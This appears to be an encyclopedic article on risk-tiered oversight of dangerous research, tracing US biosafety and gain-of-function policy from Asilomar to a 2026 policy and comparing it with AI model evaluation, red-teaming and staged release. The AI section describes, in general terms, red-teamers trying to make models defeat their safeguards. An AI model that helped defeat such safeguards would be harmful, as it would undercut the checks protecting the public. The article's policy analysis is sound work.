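# Risk-tiered review of dangerous research and its use in AI red-teaming and model release

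## What risk-tiered review is

In risk-tiered review, an overseer sorts research or technology by how much harm it could do and gives the riskiest work the closest scrutiny. Biologists have worked under such systems since the 1970s. More recently, AI developers and governments have borrowed the idea to decide how thoroughly to test a model and who may use it.

A *risk tier* is a class of work, or of AI models, with a similar potential for harm. The overseer sets the safeguards and review for the whole class in advance. A *threshold* is the measured or judged point at which work or a model moves into a higher tier. *Review intensity* is how much scrutiny a tier requires, which covers who the reviewers are, what access and independence they have, how long the review lasts, and what power they have to stop the work.

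The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed a system of this kind in August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy for laboratory work with biohazards, would let a single member of an institution's biosafety committee approve an experiment with a microbe that rarely causes serious disease. An experiment with a microbe that causes serious or lethal disease would go to the whole committee, which must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. An experiment with a newly discovered microbe that has no recommended containment level would need approval from both the committee and NIH. The policy would not apply to the lowest-risk work, such as experiments with unmodified microbes that do not make healthy adults ill.

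### Why sort at all

If all research got the same level of review, strict review would overwhelm reviewers and delay harmless work, while light review would let dangerous work through. NIH's current rules lean towards the first problem. They do not let a committee delegate a review to one of its members, however routine the experiment, according to a table of the proposed changes (NIH, 2026). NIH's slides on the same reform list as a goal a risk-based framework that lets institutions "allocate resources effectively" (NIH, 2026).

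Sorting research by risk makes sense only if most work is harmless and a small part of it carries most of the danger. Genetic engineering provides some evidence that most work is harmless. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), Talbot wrote that scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of altered DNA clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The dangerous part of the field is also small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), 190 organisations registered with the main US programme for dangerous pathogens in 2020 had laboratories at the second-highest safety level, and only eight had laboratories at the highest level.

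It is harder to say how dangerous that small group is. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects reports of US laboratory accidents, and some reports are never shared outside the institution where the accident happened. The tiers therefore rest more on expert judgement about what could go wrong than on accident counts. The first classification also matters a great deal, because a dangerous project placed in a low tier gets only a light review. The NIH draft partly guards against this by letting a reviewer who has doubts about a case refer it to the full committee.

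### From Asilomar to the biosafety levels

The practice took its modern form in a dispute over recombinant DNA, a technique first reported in 1972 for moving genes from the cells of one species into those of another. Much of the early work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in people. Researchers feared they might make a microbe more virulent, or resistant to antibiotics, and then let it escape. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause.

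The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with safeguards. Researchers were to treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement classified risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. For minimal-risk experiments, lab coats and a ban on eating and smoking were enough. For high-risk ones, workers had to pass through air locks and shower on the way out, and the laboratory had to treat its exhaust air and waste.

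To place an experiment on the scale, a researcher asked where the DNA came from and what it might do in its new host. Moving genes between bacteria that already swap them in nature needed only minimal precautions. If the species did not ordinarily exchange genes, the result was a new kind of organism, and the experiment was placed at least one level higher on the scale. Making a known human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic called for moderate or high containment, depending on its virulence. The statement asked scientists not to clone DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes at any level of containment, and not to grow more than ten litres of culture that could make a harmful product.

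Berg and colleagues described their risk estimates as "difficult and intuitive at first", treated every assignment as provisional, and warned that no classification could anticipate all situations. Individual researchers therefore remained responsible for noticing when their case needed more than the table prescribed.

NIH turned these principles into working rules. Its advisory committee first met the day after the conference, and the agency released the NIH Guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They kept a list of prohibited experiments and defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One strain depended on nutrients scarce in nature, and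 sunlight and bile acids could kill it. Each type of experiment required a set combination of physical and biological containment.

The Guidelines bound laboratories mainly as a condition of federal money, not as law. Congress considered 16 bills on the subject by the end of 1977 and passed none. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, preferred guidelines to regulations because he thought guidelines were easier for an agency to revise in a fast-moving science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

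NIH soon began to loosen its rules. Experts at a workshop in 1977 agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. It then amended the rules about every three months and exempted many more experiments. The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of recombinant DNA research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. That record alone could mean either that the rules worked or that the hazard was always small. For ordinary work with *E. coli*, the second explanation seems more likely, because no such accidents appeared as NIH relaxed the precautions.

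Today's laboratories use a closely related scale, the four *biosafety levels* (BSL-1 to BSL-4). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH describe them in a manual first issued in 1984. Each level adds rules to those of the level below. The example microbes in the table come from a CDC training lesson. Most of the rules come from the Congressional Research Service, with details for the upper two levels from Florida State University safety guidance. A safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that protects the worker, the room and the sample from one another.

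| Level | Example microbe | Hazard | Main containment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strain of *E. coli* | Little or none to healthy adults | Open bench, standard laboratory practice, protective clothing as needed |
| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Moderate | Staff with training in pathogens, restricted entry during work, safety cabinets for anything that could splash or form a mist |
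| BSL-3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Serious or lethal disease through inhalation | Infectious material handled in safety cabinets or with equivalent protection, double-door entry, inward airflow |
| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Frequently fatal disease, often with no vaccine or treatment | Gas-tight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in a separate building or isolated zone |

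A biosafety level describes the room and the way people work in it. NIH grades the microbes themselves on another four-step scale, the *risk groups*. The numbers often match but can differ. A weakened strain of a Risk Group 3 microbe may be safe to handle at a lower biosafety level, and growing a microbe in large volumes or spraying it into the air can call for a higher one. For this reason, the introduction to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory and puts a risk assessment of each protocol at its core. The institution makes the final decision on the level together with the lead researcher.

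### Permission, containment and access

A tier can govern three things. *Permission* is whether anyone may do the work. *Containment* is the conditions that keep the hazard inside while the work goes on. *Access* is who may have the results or materials. The Asilomar statement covered permission with a short list of experiments to defer, and containment with four levels. It put no limit on who could read about the work, and the conference participants agreed to share their improved bacteria freely because sharing them made everyone safer.

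Containment does nothing about a dangerous result once a journal has published it. This is a problem with *dual-use research*, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. The best-known dispute began in 2011 over two NIH-funded projects on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread through the air. At the time, H5N1 had killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Critics feared an accident, which is a matter of containment, and also feared that publication would give others the method. Some thought that nobody should do such work at all, which is a question of permission and the subject of NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

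The H5N1 projects also brought the term *gain-of-function research* into politics. Broadly, it means any research that gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as altering a bacterium to make insulin. The dispute is over research that makes a pathogen more dangerous.

Access rules can cover materials as well as publications. In the US, the Federal Select Agent Program decides which people and organisations may hold the dangerous microbes and toxins on its list. In 2023 it had 8,599 individuals and 226 organisations registered.

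### Carrying the idea over to AI

The AI systems at issue are *frontier models*, general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A model consists largely of its *weights* (or parameters), the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers examine a model for danger in two main ways. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make the model do harm or defeat its *safeguards*, to find the weaknesses before others do. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use and protecting its weights. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model.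 An evaluation may show that the model contains detailed knowledge of pathogens, while red-teamers fail to make it share that knowledge with any trick they try.

A model can also give detailed answers about pathogens without making an attacker more capable, since much of that information is in textbooks. Evaluators therefore try to measure *uplift*, how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available. They might give two similar groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. A related idea, *marginal risk*, is the risk that a model adds, given the other models and tools people can already get.

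*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviewed how biology, computer security and nuclear technology handle sensitive information, and stressed that a developer's choices about sharing a model are not "all or nothing". A developer can share the weights, the ability to prompt the model, the ability to retrain it, or only a description of what it can do, and can share any of these with the public, screened applicants or a few safety researchers. In practice, a developer may keep a model inside the company. Under *trusted access*, it gives only vetted users the model, or reserves some restricted functions for them. It may also let the public use the model through a website or programming interface while keeping the weights on its own computers. With *open weights*, anyone may download the parameters, run them and modify them. In a *staged release*,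 the developer moves through such steps over time, or puts out successively more powerful versions.

Each of the three questions from biology has a counterpart in AI. The permission question is whether to train a model, or to keep developing one that has shown a dangerous ability. Containment means protecting the weights from theft and isolating the computers that run the model during tests. Release, in any form, means giving people access to the model.

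In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a scale of AI Safety Levels based on the biosafety levels used in biology. More capable models are placed at higher levels, which require the developer to have stronger safeguards in place. The comparison is attractive because the biosafety system works and has been used for decades, but models differ from microbes in ways that could limit how much of that experience applies to AI.

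One difference is that copying a model costs almost nothing. Microbes multiply too, but a laboratory that wants a dangerous one has to obtain or build it, keep it alive and handle it without infecting the staff. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can pass on perfect copies. Wasil and colleagues point out that open release is also irreversible, whereas a developer that holds something back can still publish it later. NIH could start with strict rules in 1976 and relax them as evidence came in, but a developer that starts with open weights can't tighten access later.

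The two fields also differ in when they can assess risk. A biosafety committee usually classifies an experiment before it begins. Under the NIH draft, reviewers start from the known hazards of the parent microbe, then consider what each genetic change might add, assuming at first that every inserted sequence will work as it did in its original host. AI developers can make forecasts from earlier models, but they often learn what a new model can do only by testing it after training. By then they have already made the model, and its weights need guarding. Biologists can't always predict hazards either. The Congressional Research Service notes that experiments can unintentionally make a virus more virulent or transmissible, and the Asilomar group found random fragments of animal DNA the hardest material to classify because they might carry hidden viruses.

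## How biology rules decide which experiments are dangerous

A biosafety committee can look up the usual containment level for a known microbe, but it has more difficulty predicting which experiments might make that microbe more dangerous or produce results that someone could misuse. Since 2012 the US government has issued five policies that try to identify those experiments. The 2012 and 2014 policies relied on a list of named microbes. A 2017 policy added a separate test based on what an experiment would probably produce, and a 2024 policy combined the two methods. The current policy, dated 20 July 2026, has no list and prohibits federal funding for a class of experiments that the earlier policies only sent to review.

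### A list of microbes and a list of effects

The US government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) covered an experiment if it involved one of 15 agents (microbes or toxins) and reviewers could reasonably expect it to have one of seven effects. The agents included highly pathogenic bird flu and the microbes that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. The effects included making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resistant to treatment and changing which species it could infect.

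When an experiment matched both lists, the agency funding it decided whether it was *dual-use research of concern*, meaning that someone could directly misapply the results to threaten public health, agriculture or national security on a broad scale. If it was, the agency worked with the researcher or institution to lower the risk, for example by redesigning the experiment, tightening security or planning how to publish. The policy did not ban any experiment in advance, but if those measures were not enough, the agency could ask the researcher to leave details out of the paper, classify the work as secret or withhold the money.

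A companion policy in 2014 made universities and other research institutions apply the same two lists themselves. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had asked the public whether the lists were too short. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that 11 of the 18 comments on this question favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one, and seven favoured a wider one. One commenter suggested dropping the named microbes and reviewing any experiment with one of the seven effects. OSTP kept both lists because this kind of review would be new to many institutions. It also left out weakened strains of the 15 agents.

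A researcher can check a list in a minute, and two researchers will get the same answer, but a list leaves out a lot. The 2012 list, for example, contained no coronavirus, although the SARS outbreak had happened nine years earlier. *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists*, a commentary on this method, cites a 2009 survey of life scientists in which more than two-thirds of those who said their own work had dual-use potential would have fallen outside a list-based policy. The scientists were rating themselves, and much of their work may have posed little danger, so the survey is better evidence that lists don't match scientists' own judgments than that they miss hazards.

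### Judging the likely result

In October 2014, after the dispute over bird flu research and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

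The way out of the pause was a new test, set out in OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). The dual-use lists stayed in force beside it, but for the new test the name of the starting microbe did not matter. Reviewers had to predict what the experiment would produce and decide whether the product was a *potential pandemic pathogen*. To count as one, a pathogen had to meet two conditions:

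- It was likely to be highly transmissible, and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people.
- It was likely to be highly virulent, and likely to cause significant illness or death in people.

The guidance applied to *enhanced* pathogens of this kind, meaning those that someone's work had made more transmissible or more virulent. It did not cover viruses recovered from nature, however dangerous. OSTP also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development, even when that work modified a pathogen. An agency could fund any other project that met the definition if the project satisfied eight principles. For example, its benefits had to justify its risks, and there could be no safer method that would answer the same question equally well.

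The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, put the guidance into practice in December 2017 and ended the pause on its own research. HHS also retired an earlier funding framework that covered only H5N1 viruses able to spread among mammals through the air.

A test of this kind can cover a microbe that nobody thought to list, but people can disagree about what counts as enhancement. The best-known case began in 2014 with an NIH-funded project by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses and put them into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. The altered virus could infect human cells. Some argued that the pause should have stopped the work and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Others answered that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so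 the researchers had not enhanced it. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

Only four projects reached review under the 2017 framework, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness. NIH referred two of them in 2018, both on how bird flu viruses come to spread among mammals or through the air. HHS found them acceptable with changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and NIH released the money in 2019. HHS judged that the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects, referred in 2019 and 2024, was not acceptable as proposed. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project but no part of the 2024 one.

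Such a small number is hard to interpret. Research that could create a pandemic pathogen may be rare, researchers may have avoided it, or the definition may have missed most of it. HHS did not publish how many projects were withdrawn after it received them, and no other federal agency set up a comparable review. The 18 letters sent during the pause offer a rough comparison. Some of that work will have ended or changed by 2018, but the gap between 18 and four is consistent with a test that caught less than the pause had.

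### What the advisory board found wrong in 2023

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the government, reviewed the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies together. In January 2023, the board unanimously accepted 13 findings after agreeing on some modifications (NSABB, 2023). NIH posted the final report that March (NIH, *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board*, 2023).

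The board thought the 2017 definition was too narrow because reviewers who focused on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could miss others capable of causing a pandemic. The board recommended federal review for any pathogen that was at least moderately transmissible, at least moderately virulent, or both, and was also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, because it thought review should depend on the pathogen an experiment might produce, not on the experiment's purpose or method. Urgent public health work would get a fast review instead.

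The board found that the list in the older policies had done what its designers intended but covered only a small fraction of the life sciences. It called lists "inherently less adaptive" than other approaches. Some institutions were already voluntarily reviewing all their pathogen research. The board recommended checking research on every human, animal or plant pathogen for the seven effects, which is close to what the lone commenter had proposed to OSTP a decade earlier. It also objected to the word "directly" in the phrase "directly misapplied", because a reviewer could use it to dismiss a serious threat.

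Scientists at the meeting disagreed about whether anyone could apply such a test. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, said it is difficult to predict how a virus will spread among people. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said a "reasonable expectation" of transmissibility was too subjective and assumed knowledge that researchers do not have. Tom Inglesby, the centre's director, supported the new definition and the attention to the work's anticipated end state. In a written comment, the Center for Health Security (2023) said it was "seriously concerned" that the board's draft still omitted several of its most important recommendations.

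One board member, the virologist Mark Denison, agreed that the list left out dangerous pathogens but worried that the replacement was too broad. He pointed out that the draft had no quick way to exclude harmless work that met the wider definition. Government auditors were reviewing the same rules around the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* compared the auditors' review with the board's and listed clearer language as the first theme they shared.

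### Two categories

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the earlier policies into one. It kept a list for identifying research that could be misused and an outcome test for identifying research that could cause a pandemic.

*Category 1* replaced the dual-use lists. It expanded the agent list well beyond the original 15, to include everything regulated by the Federal Select Agent Program, all Risk Group 4 pathogens and most of Risk Group 3. It also replaced the seven effects with nine experimental outcomes. A project fell into Category 1 only if it matched both lists and was judged to have results that someone could misapply with little or no modification. The test no longer specified that the results could be "directly" misapplied.

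*Category 2* covered pathogens with pandemic potential and required review by the department as well as the funding agency. Following part of the board's advice, the policy lowered the bar from "highly virulent" to moderate or severe disease, but a pathogen still had to be capable of both wide spread and serious harm. Guidance reproduced by Texas Tech University describes three routes into the category. A researcher could enhance a pathogen that already had pandemic potential, give that potential to one that lacked it, or work with an extinct pandemic pathogen such as the 1918 flu virus, even without changing it. Surveillance and vaccine work was now only "typically" outside the category, so researchers had to watch for unexpected results.

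The drafters also addressed the complaint about subjectivity by defining "reasonably anticipated". An outcome qualified if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even without high confidence. The definition set no percentage, though it excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That year President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might involve dangerous gain of function and to write a replacement for the policy.

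### The 2026 table

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a move from lists to risk. It applies to any *biological agent*, which covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin able to harm a living thing, and also those that can spoil food, damage equipment or degrade natural resources. The classification depends on seven outcomes:

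1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against the agent
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs, vaccines or other protective measures in medicine or agriculture, or helping it to escape detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
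5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to the agent
7. generating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

Mirror organisms are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear these microbes could threaten all life on Earth.

The policy sorts research into four rows, two for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and two for international research.

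| Category | What falls into it | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF research | Work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of the seven outcomes, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Work with a biological agent that could potentially result in at least one of the seven outcomes, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Permissible after an independent third-party body reviews the project and makes a recommendation, to ensure that it is not DGOF research |
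| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the US by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | Life sciences research that could reasonably threaten public health, public safety, or economic or national security, in a country whose oversight cannot ensure compliance with US standards | Permissible only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's ability to provide adequate oversight |

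The third row depends on the place and the people, not the experiment. A harmless crop study in a country of concern is therefore as ineligible as a study of a deadly virus.

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects from 2012. The 2012 policy required a review when an experiment matched one of the effects and involved one of 15 agents. The 2026 policy applies to any microbe, and an experiment that aims at one of the outcomes loses its funding if the consequences could be serious enough. The 2012 policy also exempted experiments that disrupted immunity if they had a clinical or agricultural justification, and the 2026 policy removes that exemption.

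### Where prohibited work ends and potential work begins

Both gain-of-function rows require that the work could have *significant negative societal consequences*. The policy defines these as substantial harm to an area such as public health, agriculture or the economy, and gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Because both rows share this condition, whether work is banned or reviewed depends on three verbs.

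"Seeks" is the easiest to apply because it concerns the project's aim. A proposal to make a virus more transmissible in order to learn which mutations have that effect seeks the fourth outcome. "Achieves" concerns what happened. An experiment with an innocent aim and a low predicted risk still becomes prohibited research if the microbe turns out to have changed in one of the seven ways and the consequences could be serious. The researcher then has to stop and report it.

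The hard cases fall under "has a substantial risk of achieving", because the policy does not define "substantial risk". It defines "has the potential" to mean that experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which is almost the same wording that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated". If "could potentially" in the second row also means this, researchers know roughly where review begins but not where the ban begins.

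Suppose a team infects ferrets with an unmodified flu virus from a sick bird to see whether it already spreads between mammals. The team does not intend to change the virus, but viruses mutate as they multiply, and this one might adapt to its new host. Experts might put the chance of that at one in twenty. This is more than trivial, so the project probably needs review. If the chance is also substantial, the project is prohibited, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it is.

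It is also unclear how a project's benefits affect whether it is prohibited. A footnote to the definition of DGOF research states that some work will contribute to vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. This could mean that a large enough benefit takes a project out of the prohibited class, or that no benefit can do so and the footnote applies only to projects under review. The 2017 and 2024 policies were clearer because reviewers first decided whether a project was covered, and then whether its benefits justified its risks.

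The table is also in some tension with the definitions. It makes potential DGOF research (the second row) eligible for funding. A researcher with such a project must submit a risk mitigation plan, which the U.S. government defines as a plan to ensure that no DGOF research takes place. It adds that the plan is not a way to allow "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Taken literally, this would mean redesigning every potential DGOF project until it no longer counted as one.

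### Work done only on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational (*in silico*) research, even the design of a new form of biological agent, unless it involves an entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory and the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF research. A group of officials from several agencies is to monitor work that involves both biology and AI.

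This continues a long reluctance to regulate biological research done on computers. In comments on its draft policy in 2013, OSTP received two requests to cover such work, but the final 2014 policy did not cover it. In 2023, NSABB advised against reviewing it but warned institutions to be aware of the risks. The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen.

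An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2025), published before the 2026 policy, criticised US policy for a "static model of risk" built around physical things such as pathogens, samples and access to laboratories. It noted that scientists can now store DNA as data and run some experiments on laptops. The 2026 policy addresses this only in part. It bars a federally funded researcher who designs a more transmissible virus on a computer from building the virus with federal money. But it puts no general restriction on producing the design, which someone else might obtain and use to build the virus.

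### The H5N1 experiments under each policy

The 2011 bird flu projects are a useful test of these definitions. Researchers altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which are often used in flu research as stand-ins for people. None of the five policies existed when the teams did the work, and the biosecurity board considered the papers only when they were ready for publication. According to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, the government issued its first dual-use policy on 29 March 2012. This was the first system for classifying such experiments, and officials were still deciding what to do about the H5N1 work when it was issued. The health secretary agreed with the board's recommendations on the revised papers on 20 April.

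The experiments would clearly have met that policy's criteria, because highly pathogenic bird flu was on the list of agents and the work increased transmissibility and changed the host range. The funding agency would have had to decide whether the work was dual-use research of concern, and could then have funded it with safeguards.

The 2017 test takes more judgement to apply, because its conditions concern people and the evidence came from ferrets. Wild H5N1 was often fatal in people but rarely spread between them. A version that spread through the air between mammals might well have met both conditions. HHS's decisions support that reading, since two of the four projects it reviewed were on the transmissibility of bird flu viruses, and it allowed both with changes. Under the 2024 policy, the experiments would have matched Category 1 and very probably Category 2. Research that met both definitions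 was treated as Category 2, the stricter one, but could still be funded.

The answer changes in 2026. The researchers set out to make the virus spread between mammals, so they were seeking the fourth and fifth outcomes, and a pandemic flu virus could clearly do serious harm to society. The project therefore belongs in the first row, which means federal agencies may not fund it, and the review in the second row cannot change that. The only apparent exception is in the footnote about medical countermeasures.

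Microbiologists sometimes select drug-resistant bacteria on purpose, because the mutations reveal how the drug works. The table compares the H5N1 experiments with a more ordinary experiment of this kind, which makes tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a standard drug.

| Policy | H5N1 made to spread between ferrets | Tuberculosis made resistant to a drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Covered; fundable with safeguards | Not covered, because tuberculosis is not on the list |
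| 2017 | Probably covered; fundable after review by the department | Not covered, because drug resistance is not greater transmissibility or virulence |
| 2024 | Probably Category 2; fundable after review by the department | Outside Category 1, which exempts tuberculosis by name, and unlikely to meet the test for Category 2 |
| 2026 | Prohibited | Matches the third outcome; prohibited if it could have significant negative societal consequences |

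The 2026 policy replaced strict review with a ban for H5N1. The tuberculosis experiment, which previously needed no special review, may now be banned, depending on how a reviewer interprets one phrase.

### The dispute over the 2026 definitions

Tuberculosis has become central to the argument over the new wording. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 because they might involve dangerous gain of function, and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Scientists objected that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable, and that agencies had also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Agencies suspended the projects under the president's order, not the finished policy, but the policy mostly keeps the order's language. The projects remain on hold until agencies have the new system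 running.

The agencies made forty suspensions in one year, far more than the four reviews HHS conducted in the life of the 2017 framework. The counts aren't directly comparable because the agencies suspended work that *might* qualify, while HHS reviewed only work that NIH had already judged to qualify. Still, the suspensions were concentrated on tuberculosis research, which suggests that rules based on outcomes, without a list of agents, cover a good deal of research that nobody had previously treated as a pandemic risk.

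Gronvall, who had called the board's 2023 proposal too broad, said its successor was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Other microbiologists had made related arguments in 2023. Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University told the board that the largest new viral threats come from nature, not laboratories, and that delays could hold back new antiviral drugs. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona said the response to COVID-19 was built on research that had been done safely before the pandemic.

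Critics of gain-of-function research start from the worst case, a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. They argue that the experiments have not produced vaccines or drugs, and that safer methods could answer many of the same questions. Defenders reply that only a gain-of-function experiment can prove that a wild virus can acquire pandemic traits. If the critics are right, case-by-case review is the wrong approach, because one mistaken approval could do more harm than all the approved work does good. Some members of Congress have therefore sought bans. One bill, first introduced in the 2021–2022 Congress, would have ended federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more able to cause disease, and for the enhancement of other potential pandemic pathogens.

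The 2026 policy includes the prohibition these critics wanted, but its boundary is unclear. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too permissive or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules.

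Lipsitch's point follows from how the definition works. A cautious university might read "substantial risk" as any real chance and give up useful research on treatable diseases. A university that wanted to keep its grants might say that a risky experiment merely "could potentially" change the virus. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2025, before the policy existed, that a broad definition could disrupt research that raises no safety concern and that a narrow one could have little effect. It also warned that people could manipulate either kind to keep work outside the rules.

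A list of exempt microbes would remove some of the difficulty, as the 2024 policy's exemption for tuberculosis did. Worked examples of experiments that are and aren't covered would also help. The 2024 policy came with example experiments for each category, whereas the 2026 policy leaves the review standards to guidance from the funding agencies.

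## Who reviews dangerous biology and how closely

In biology, researchers usually apply definitions like these to their own work first, and then a committee at their institution does. Outside reviewers see only a small share of the research.

### Approval levels for DNA work and for studies on people

The current NIH Guidelines, which cover recombinant and synthetic DNA, set out who must approve each kind of experiment.

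| Who reviews | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's director and the institution's biosafety committee | Approval before the work starts | Giving a microbe a drug-resistance trait it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| NIH staff and the committee | Approval before the work starts | Cloning the gene for a toxin that is lethal at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight |
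| The committee, alongside an ethics board | Approval before the trial starts | Transferring altered genes into people |
| The committee | Approval before the work starts | Altering the genes of a microbe that causes human disease |
| The committee | Notice when the work starts | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only BSL-1 containment |
| Nobody | No review | Copying harmless DNA in the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |

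NIH reviews only the top two kinds of experiment. For the mouse experiment, the researcher can begin on the day the committee receives the notice, so the work may already be under way when the committee checks it.

Research on people has three levels of review under the federal rules known as the Common Rule. An *exempt* study, such as most anonymous surveys, generally needs no review by an ethics board. Federal guidance advises institutions not to let researchers decide for themselves that their studies are exempt. *Expedited* review is for studies that carry no more risk than daily life or a routine medical check-up and use procedures on a government list, such as taking a small blood sample. One experienced board member can approve the study or ask for changes but cannot reject it. Other studies go to the *full board*, which has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone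 from outside the institution.

Only the full ethics board can reject a study, which prevents one hostile reviewer from blocking research. But under expedited review, one lenient reviewer could still approve a study that puts participants at risk, so it is important that only low-risk studies are expedited. NIH wants its proposed biosafety policy to make biosafety committees more consistent with ethics boards, and letting a single committee member approve research would help do that.

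After approval, scrutiny also rises with risk. Under the current Guidelines, an institution normally has 30 days to report a significant accident, according to NIH's table of changes. It must immediately report an overt exposure at BSL-2, and any overt or potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

### A proposal under the July 2026 policy

The 2026 policy adds a longer route for potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which can be funded after outside review. Suppose the team that wants to infect ferrets with an unmodified bird flu virus has a project in this class.

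Review starts with the lead researcher, who must determine before applying for money whether the work meets either gain-of-function definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the answer is no, the proposal skips most of the steps below unless the university or the funding agency disagrees. Here the researcher answers that the work may qualify, and so prepares an initial risk-benefit analysis with the university's *institutional review entity*. This is a committee of at least five people with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge the work and no conflict of interest. The U.S. government encourages universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee but does not require it.

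A designated university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate. The funding agency checks the attestation and can flag a project that the university missed. If the agency is considering funding the ferret study, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and the risk mitigation plan. In the plan, the ferret team might promise to sequence the virus from every animal and stop if it finds signs of adaptation to mammals. The plan also covers safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on who can enter the laboratory, and warning journals before submitting a paper.

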